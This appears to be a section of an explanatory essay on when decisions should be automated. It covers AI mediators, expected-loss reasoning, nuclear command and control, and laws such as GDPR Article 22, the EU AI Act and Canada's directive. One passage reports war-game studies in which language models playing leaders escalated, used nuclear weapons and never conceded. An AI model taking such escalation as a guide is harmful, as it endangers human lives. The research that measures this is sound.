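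Researchers have looked for faster ways to write such rules. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible deliveries. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a points count combined the rankings into a recommendation. Lee and colleagues reported that the process made the distribution fairer and exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. But the participants had to decide how much weight to give each group's models, and the points count violates Arrow's third condition.

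Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried a similar approach with kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Freedman and colleagues used the public's priorities only to choose between sets that tied.

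Researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient ought to count. Eighty mentioned age, 53 mentioned habits such as diet or drug use, and 44 mentioned general health. The researchers then asked another 289 people to choose between imaginary patients who were aged 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These features make eight types of patient and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28. People chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker in remission in 6.4%.

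A statistical model turned the answers into a score p for each type of patient, so that the probability of people choosing type i over type j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Freedman and colleagues used these scores as weights in simulations of five years of matching. Both the original algorithm and the new one matched about 62% of patients. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance under the original, but under the new one the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. So even a rule that only breaks ties can make a large difference to some people. The order of the scores mattered much more than their size, and nearly all the effect fell on patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types.

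Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, because they would want patients, donors, surgeons and others to help set them. The people who put 30-year-olds first had an average age of 37, and a panel of older patients might have answered differently. The scoring model can also hide disagreement. In the housing vote, each measure wins one contest by two to one and loses another by the same margin, so the model would give all three the same score and predict an even split in every contest, although each has a clear majority.

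### AI mediators

People who disagree may also be able to find a position that more of them can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built for this purpose, called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In the experiments, groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

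1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the statements that the group sees.
4. The group ranks these statements, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the group votes again.

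To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Participants in other groups preferred revised statements to the first versions 64% to 68% of the time. Groups were also less divided after using the AI mediator, but not after simply exchanging opinions.

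The human mediators in the comparison were randomly chosen participants, and professional mediators might have done better. The comparison also covered only statements written before the critiques, because the human mediators had no chance to revise theirs. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges thought the AI captured the majority's view better, but found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. After the critiques, the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight, according to the developers' 2026 paper.

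People disagree about whether a minority should get extra weight. Because the system includes an election, its developers had to choose a voting rule, and they picked one that keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. That property is sensible, but no rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. In the housing vote, where the three majorities are the same size, their rule would produce a three-way tie.

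Other researchers have criticised the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the system's training data, targets and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A group that agrees on a mild statement may have stopped discussing what divides it. The developers partly answer this by allowing for statements that set out where the group disagrees, which a council could then put to a vote.

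The participants also had little at stake in the experiments. Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, ask whether people would take part in good faith if the result affected real policy. Someone who expects to lose a housing allowance has a reason to misstate her opinion if that would move the group's statement in her favour. They also warn that a system combining thousands of opinions might produce bland statements that would be hard to check. They suggest working in stages instead, dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten and then having the system combine the groups' statements.

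### What disagreement rules out

A machine could look for common ground on the housing budget, apply a rule the parties have agreed on, or impose a settlement. The parties' disagreement is a reason to object only if the machine imposes a settlement that nobody with authority over the budget has approved.

An AI mediator that looks for common ground doesn't make the decision, because the parties can reject its drafts. It might suggest building fewer flats and using the rest of the money to raise allowances slightly, a compromise not on the council's list. The main danger is that officials treat its statement as the public's verdict. Tessler and colleagues say its outputs should be proposals, not binding policies.

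A computer can apply a rule that the parties have agreed on, even if they disagree about everything else. The parties need to know what the rule does, have some way to change it, and be able to challenge its results in cases its writers did not foresee. Under both the new kidney formula and the liver allocation rules in the previous section, people settle the trade-off and a computer then does the arithmetic.

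When the parties agree on neither an outcome nor a rule, somebody may still have to impose a settlement before the budget deadline. A program would have no right to pick the tax cut because its developer preferred one way of adding up scores. A consultant or benefits officer who did the same would have no right either, and an officer's values may differ from those of the council that made the policy. The council has the right to decide because residents elected it and can vote it out, not merely because its members are human.

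People could authorise a machine to settle a dispute, much as two companies agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. If everyone affected had freely consented, their disagreement would no longer be a reason to object to the machine deciding. Such consent is easier to imagine for two companies than for a city, where many of those affected will never have been asked.

A program can still help a council that has to impose a settlement by working out which measure wins under several voting rules and several weightings of the groups. If the same measure wins every time, the council need not argue about the method. Otherwise, the council can see which groups gain from each method, and it has to defend the one it chooses.

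### People without a seat

The result of all these methods depends on who takes part. Suppose the waiting families have no vote because they do not yet live in the city. The tenants and the taxpayers both prefer higher allowances to new flats, so new flats will lose under any rule that respects unanimous preferences. Excluding the families has removed the option they wanted most and made the remaining groups look more united. An AI mediator could then accurately report that all the participants had found common ground.

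Dobbe and colleagues also count people affected only indirectly as stakeholders, so those in the housing budget could include landlords, tenants' children and people who will pay taxes in thirty years. A council cannot consult all of them, and giving each group one vote would be arbitrary, because a hundred landlords would count as much as ten thousand tenants. Freedman and colleagues point out that expertise does not settle who should take part, since medical training is little help in judging how much it should matter that a patient has young children.

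AI could let many more people contribute, but they would still need time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf, notes that people using an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. A representative could do that work for a tenant with two jobs, but it might get her views wrong, as the AI proxy for end-of-life decisions sometimes did. Language models can also be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages, so these people may be misrepresented more often.

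Human advocates also have to guess. A councillor who speaks for future residents has never met them, and a charity that speaks for homeless families has its own priorities. But some families can attend a meeting and tell the charity it is wrong, while a mistaken prediction inside a program may go unnoticed. An agency that uses AI representatives could show each person what the system said on their behalf and let them correct it before the vote. For people who can't be reached in time, such as families who have not yet moved to the city, the council can at least prefer measures that a later vote could reverse.

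## Do high stakes by themselves call for a human?

The philosopher Kozlovski (2023) argues in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that high stakes alone don't require a human to decide, though many people think they do. He points out that people already let AI systems trade stocks, decide who is eligible for a loan and drive cars, so the stakes can't be what separates the decisions people may delegate from those they may not. He would instead reserve for humans hard choices of the kind Chang describes.

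The examples show that few people treat high stakes as a sufficient reason to keep a machine from making a decision, though banks automating loan decisions doesn't prove that they should. Stakes might still matter in combination with other factors. Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, combines them with predictability.

### The expected-loss rule

Dhar, who has built prediction systems for finance and healthcare, plots problems by how much better than chance the best available system does and how serious the consequences of an error are. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", separates problems for machines from problems for people, so the more serious an error would be, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine handles it. Dhar assigns online advertising to machines because mistakes there do little harm. He leaves the diagnosis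 of diabetes to doctors because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb. Problems cross the line as systems improve or as laws change the consequences of a mistake.

The map does not show how often people make mistakes. Dhar puts long-term investing at the unpredictable end and notes that people typically do no better than chance at it. Investors would therefore gain nothing by leaving it to a fund manager just because machines can't predict it.

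A simple rule adds the missing comparison. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, p the probability that the machine gets the case wrong, and c the cost of a person's time. Let h now stand for the probability that the person gets it wrong, not for the harm of a wrongful stop as before. The machine's expected cost is pL, and the person's is hL + c. The person is the better choice when

pL > hL + c, or equivalently p > h + c/L.

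The table shows the results if the person errs in 3% of cases and her time costs 4.

| Loss from an error (L) | Person is better if p is above | Expected cost: person | Expected cost: machine that errs in 5% of cases | Expected cost: machine that errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 34 | 50 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 3.04% | 304 | 500 | 200 |

Higher stakes strengthen the case for whichever makes fewer mistakes, the person or the machine. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, raising the stakes from 100 to 1,000 makes it worth paying for a person. But the machine error rate above which a person is worth paying for never falls below the person's own error rate, so no stakes are high enough to justify replacing the machine that errs in 2% of cases. Insisting on a person in that case would waste 5 at the lowest stakes and 104 at the highest.

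The answer also depends on whose loss goes into L. A wrongful stop may cost a benefits agency 100 in repayments and paperwork, but L may be 1,000 for the woman who loses her flat. If the program errs in 5% of cases, automation is the better choice using the agency's figure, but an officer is better using hers. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), a textbook chapter, makes a similar point about insurers, who may decline to gather information that would help their customers more than themselves. In credit card fraud, by contrast, US law caps the customer's loss at $50 under certain conditions, so the bank bears most of the cost of its mistakes.

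Applying the rule requires estimating p for the case at hand, which is harder than estimating an average. A later section discusses this problem. Even with a good estimate, the rule leaves out several things people mean when they call a decision high-stakes.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

The rule assumes that the office must decide now. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why that can be a mistake when one option is permanent. They were writing about building on wild land. A developer can put off building until next year, but can't restore a valley after building on it. If useful information may arrive in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to someone indifferent to risk.

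Suppose there is an 80% chance that the woman is not entitled to her allowance. Stopping it wrongly causes a loss of 100, because she loses the flat for good. Paying it wrongly causes a loss of 60 if the payments never stop, and 10 if they last one more month. If the office had to choose today, it should stop the allowance, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 0.8 × 60 = 48 for continuing. But if a payroll record will settle the question next month, continuing to pay until then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

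If the office could instead limit the loss from a wrongful stop to 5 by repaying her before the landlord acts, stopping today would have an expected loss of only 1, and the office would have no reason to wait. Large losses and irreversible losses should therefore be handled differently.

Waiting also helps only if the office is likely enough to learn something from it. Let q be the probability that the record arrives, and suppose the office stops the allowance if it doesn't. The expected loss from waiting is then 8 + 20(1 − q), which is less than 20 only if q is above 40%. In some cases delay does permanent harm. A donated liver becomes unusable, for example, and a stroke patient loses more brain cells.

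Irreversibility doesn't by itself call for a person, since a program can hold a file for thirty days as well as an officer can. But it is a reason to treat the options differently. The office could let the program continue an allowance on its own but require an officer's consent to stop one, because it can correct a wrongful payment at next month's review, while a tenant who loses a flat may not get it back. The officer's consent is useful if she uses the delay to look for the missing record.

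### One flaw in thousands of cases

The rule also applies to cases one at a time. An agency with 10,000 claims and an error rate of 2% expects 200 wrong decisions, whoever makes them. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be close to 200, because its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. If a program instead has a 2% chance of having a flaw that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes, the expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

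Most systems fall between these extremes. If N is the number of cases and ρ the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation is

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

A correlation of just 0.01 raises it from 14 to about 141.

This matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A town with 300 emergency beds could house 200 wrongly evicted families a month, but not 10,000 at once. It also matters when people have no alternative, which is true of benefits claimants, and of job applicants if every employer uses the same program.

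One advantage of shared errors is that a single repair can fix them all, but somebody has to find the flaw first. Barocas and colleagues mention the British postmasters whom courts convicted of theft or fraud on the basis of flawed software. Hundreds of convictions followed over twenty years. Human courts did not stop the errors from spreading, because they accepted evidence from the same software. Officers who share a manual and a training course will also make some of the same mistakes. A human decision protects against shared errors only if the person has evidence that does not come from the software.

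### Extreme losses with unknown odds

For very large losses, the rule may give no usable answer. If an error would cost a billion dollars, the expected loss is $1,000 when p is one in a million and $1 million when p is one in a thousand. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, an agency needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and to be as confident that p is below one in a million, it needs about three million.

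The trials must also resemble the cases that matter. Dhar suggests that the biggest challenge may be "edge cases" that are new to the machine, because nobody knows how it will act. He prefers to rely on human common sense in such cases. But a person's error rate is just as hard to measure for an event she may never face in her career.

When nobody knows either error rate, a designer can require two safeguards that fail for different reasons. If each misses one dangerous error in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. People and programs often make different mistakes, so a person can be a good second safeguard, but not if she sees only what the program shows her.

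### Answering, listening and standing in someone's place

Some arguments for having a human decide would hold even if the machine were known to be more accurate. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that people value how a decision is made as well as its outcome, and that a human judge can answer for a sentence to the person who receives it. A program can explain a sentence, but it has no conscience and can't lose its job. Barocas and colleagues warn that software often makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision, because the decision seems to come from no one.

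They also reject a common defence of automation, that human minds are as hard to inspect as programs. Decisions about jobs, loans and benefits usually come from bureaucracies, not from individuals acting as they see fit. Bureaucracies follow fixed rules, give reasons and allow appeals partly because individual officials are biased and hard to understand. Automation can remove these protections. An agency can often rebuild them around a program, but this reduces the savings. Answerability therefore requires someone who will defend the decision and can change it, but it is less clear that this person must have made it.

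People also want to be heard, and a claimant can tell an officer something that no form covers. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated system for deciding who should receive a state-funded caregiver. One of its questions was whether the applicant had any foot problems. A human assessor answered no for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee, and the form had no place to record the amputation.

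A language model can read whatever a claimant writes, which weakens the argument that only a person can take in unexpected facts. But being heard is also a matter of respect. Barocas and colleagues note that removing people from a process may make claimants feel that the institution doesn't consider them worth listening to. That feeling might fade as people get used to machines, or it might be correct if the agency only wants to cut costs.

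In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror could one day be a defendant but a program could not, so better technology would not remove this reason for using a human. The argument suits juries better than benefits offices, where an officer with a secure job may never need a housing allowance. Being liable to judgement also doesn't ensure that a juror will judge well.

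### A claim to the more accurate decision

If officers make more mistakes than a program would, acting on these values can mean that some claimants lose their homes. A mother who loses her flat might reasonably prefer the right decision to a hearing. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that there is a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

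A model that is more accurate than a human may still not be accurate enough. Barocas and colleagues report that deployed models for predicting which children are at risk of abuse typically have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen child who will suffer abuse than to a randomly chosen child who won't, so guessing would score 0.5. A small improvement could keep some children out of foster care. But parents who wrongly lose a child will take little comfort from hearing that no better prediction was available. They might object just as strongly to a social worker with the same error rate.

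An agency can often respect both claims by letting a program decide and giving anyone who objects a hearing before a person who can overturn the result. The claims conflict when involving a person makes the outcome worse. Which claim should then take priority depends partly on what the decision does. A diagnosis provides a service, and few patients would accept a missed stroke in exchange for having an accountable doctor. A criminal sentence also expresses blame on behalf of a community, and predicting reoffending accurately does not give a program the standing to express that blame. Correcting an overpayment is closer to making a diagnosis, while accusing the woman of fraud is closer to imposing a sentence.

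### Human control of nuclear weapons

A decision to launch nuclear weapons could cause enormous, irreversible loss, and nobody can test a decision-maker on thousands of real nuclear crises. In November 2024 the US and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call this agreement a valuable first step.

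Progress since then has been limited. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian news report whose claims need confirmation, states that the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. According to the same report, the United States, China and Russia are seeking an agreement around the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Any such agreement would be difficult to verify because software can't be inspected by satellite, the way missile silos can be counted.

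A promise to reserve the final choice for humans also leaves earlier stages of the decision open to automation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms-control officials, treats the 2024 agreement as only a starting point and discusses how AI is starting to enter command and early-warning systems. A president could keep full authority to launch while relying on AI to detect whether an attack was under way.

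RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, describes two false alarms from early-warning systems. In 1960 a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising Moon. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five approaching American missiles. Procedure required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to tell his superiors, but he judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and did not report it.

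A short calculation shows why an alarm from a good detector can still be unreliable. Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that a radar detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

A program could do this calculation if its designers supplied the right figures. Petrov added knowledge of military strategy that had not gone into the warning. His example shows that a person can be a valuable second safeguard, but not how many other officers would have done the same.

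Some strategists nevertheless see advantages in automation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. If it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with them, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, so even this system kept a person in the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use full automation to support aggression. An invader's threat to launch if NATO intervenes is hard to believe while a leader can still back down. It is more believable if a machine will carry it out, because the machine can't reconsider, but that would be disastrous if the alarm were false.

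### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

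All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. Some simulations escalated suddenly, with no pattern the researchers could predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. These models are now old, and the researchers described the work as a proof of concept.

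In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between newer models playing rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
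|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases, a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options to make a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

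GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test without time pressure would therefore have given a misleading estimate of how it behaves under pressure. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

The game's rules may explain some of the escalation, because whichever side escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models also received descriptions of their leaders, one of whom was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. He had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more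 aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

A model's instructions also affect how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model from the company Mistral to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

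However, they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a leader who surrendered at once would have a low escalation score too. If fewer than fifty extra words can change a model's behaviour this much, a careless or hostile change to its instructions might make it more dangerous.

These experiments do not show how often a model would make the wrong decision in a real crisis. The human record is not much more informative. Payne points out that people have only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons and that no great-power crisis in that time led to their use, so nobody knows how people would behave under greater pressure. Because both error rates are unknown, the expected-loss rule can't be used to determine whether a human or a model should decide.

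The better argument for human control of a launch is that it can preserve time to discover a mistake. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to confirm that the attack is real and still retaliate, while a launch in response to a false alarm cannot be undone. This argument would weaken if AI made submarines easy to find, a possibility the ChinaTalk interview also raises. The argument also applies only to starting a launch, so a machine could still be allowed to delay one or warn that an alarm looks false. But Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to carry out a machine's advice with little thought, and a president with three minutes to decide would have little time to question it.

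## Which decisions do laws reserve for humans?

Most laws on automated decisions cover loans, jobs, benefits and medical care, and lawmakers have to describe in advance which of millions of decisions need a person. Some laws base this on whether an official has discretion. Others base it on how seriously a decision affects someone, the field in which an organisation uses the software, or how heavily the organisation relies on the result.

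The laws also differ in what they require of the person. Some reserve the decision for a person, who must make the final choice. Others let a machine decide if anyone affected can turn to a person afterwards, and still others require only that someone be able to stop the system.

### Discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, reprinted by Lexmea) allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment ("weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum"). Discretion is an official's legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes once the facts are settled, such as whether to order the owner of an illegal building to pull it down. A margin of assessment concerns whether a legal condition holds, in matters where courts largely accept the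 authority's judgement, such as the grading of an exam.

According to Guckelberger's lecture on algorithms in public administration, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024), the federal legislature added the section in 2016, and most German states have since copied it. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* contains the same test for broadcasting fees. A regional broadcaster can send fee notices automatically because the law fixes who owes what.

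The test of whether an office has discretion comes closest to value conflict of all the tests in these laws. If an office "may" stop an allowance under a statute, someone still has to weigh public money against the tenant's home, whereas the legislature has already done that weighing if the office "must" stop it.

Discretion is a poor guide to how difficult a decision is, though. An officer may find it very hard to tell whether three deposits were wages or loans, but she has no discretion because only one answer is right and a court can check it. Section 35a would not stop a program from deciding that point, but it would stop one from choosing whether to give someone an extra week to send in a form, if the law leaves that choice to the office. A legislature can also remove discretion by changing "may" to "must", and section 35a would then no longer stop a program from making the decision,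 even though the values still conflict.

German tax and social law use a looser test. As Guckelberger explains, an authority in these fields can fully automate an act unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under the Tax Code, one such reason is that a taxpayer has written something in the free-text field of her return. Tax offices that use software to pick out risky returns must also have officials examine a random sample. In social law, which covers housing allowances, the authority must consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the program would miss, such as a sister's loans described in a letter. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, a chapter on section 35a, notes that the general procedure act includes the same requirement in its duty to investigate.

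This looser test can cover uncertain, unusual or complex cases that involve no discretion, but the authority mostly decides for itself which cases those are.

### Effect on the person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, uses a decision's effect on a person as its criterion. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Stopping a housing allowance has a legal effect, but showing someone a different advertisement usually has neither a legal nor a similarly significant effect.

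Article 22 has exceptions that let an organisation automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to "obtain human intervention", express a view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. A government that wants to automate decisions about allowances can therefore pass a law permitting it, so Article 22 reserves fewer decisions for humans than its first sentence suggests.

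The word "solely" also lets a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign a refusal based on a program's score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it replied that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

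The judgment extends the test from the choice itself to the earlier stage of analysis, but it gives no figure for how much reliance counts as "strong". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its digital omnibus package. Under the proposed wording, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the plan as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

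Member states seem to have resisted the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. They began examining the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council's draft appears to drop those changes. Article 22 stays as it is unless the Council and the European Parliament both adopt an amendment.

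The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, let her respond and give her access to a human who can intervene. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under these rules, a British agency could let a program stop the woman's allowance and involve an officer only if she asks.

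### Area of use

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by what organisations use them for. It lists eight areas in which certain uses are high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. In essential services, high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. A program that grants housing allowances is therefore high-risk even when the individual case is simple. The Act exempts systems that do only minor work, such as preparing documents for an official, unless they profile people.

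Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. They do not have to decide each case. A program that stopped people's allowances automatically while an officer watched with a stop button might satisfy Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

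The Act does reserve one kind of decision for humans. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another bodily feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. According to a recital, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so this one does not reserve judgments for humans as a numbered article would.

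Reversibility also matters, but only in deciding what goes on the list. When the Commission considers adding a use, it must take into account how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment to the EU's AI Act moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the EU split its AI Act amendments from the rest of the omnibus to extend the deadline in time. Member states confirmed a compromise on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), and the National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had entered into force.

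### Graded impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels by impact. A program can decide alone at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV "the final decision must be made by a human". Level I decisions have minor effects that are brief and reversible, and Level II decisions have moderate effects that are probably still reversible. Level III decisions have serious effects that "can be difficult to reverse", and Level IV decisions have very serious effects that are irreversible.

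This is the clearest reservation in any of these laws, and the only one that depends directly on reversibility. Stopping a housing allowance would probably be at Level III, because the recipient could lose their flat, which is difficult to reverse.

Departments determine the level with a questionnaire, which covers more of the criteria than the four definitions do. Officials state whether the stakes are very high and how long the effects last. They also state whether the system replaces decisions that require judgement or discretion, whether its algorithm will be hard to explain, and whether the field attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits. Such scrutiny or lawsuits are a rough sign that people disagree.

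However, the answers all go into one score, so, as with any scalarisation, a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another. A project needs more than 50% of the maximum to reach Level III. If a department has enough safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, the directive deducts 15% from the score. A project that scored 55% would then drop to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision, even though consulting more people about the program does not make it any easier for a tenant to get her flat back.

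### Reliance on the machine

American states have recently written tests that depend on how heavily a person relied on the software. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids some uses outright, such as inferring a worker's race, religion or other protected status. Its rules on human review cover only discipline and dismissal, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) sets two tests for these decisions. An employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to make them. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

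Suppose a warehouse program gives a worker a low productivity score and recommends firing him. His manager can't dismiss him on the score alone. If the score is the main reason, someone has to check it, for example by reading his personnel file or interviewing his colleagues. But the law also allows the score to be checked against the data that produced it. If his barcode scanner was broken, that data will be wrong too, and it will appear to support the low score.

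The statute does not define "primarily relies", and the National Law Review predicts that employers and workers will litigate its meaning. The statute partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human review and notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

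The law is narrower than its supporters first wanted. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) let workers sue for damages and covered "deactivation", which means cutting off someone who works through an app. A union can also waive the final law's rules in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. Few other provisions in these laws let the people affected agree on their own rule.

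California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply to a different set of decisions, which Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation* lists as finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to decide, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must treat the decision as automated, give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

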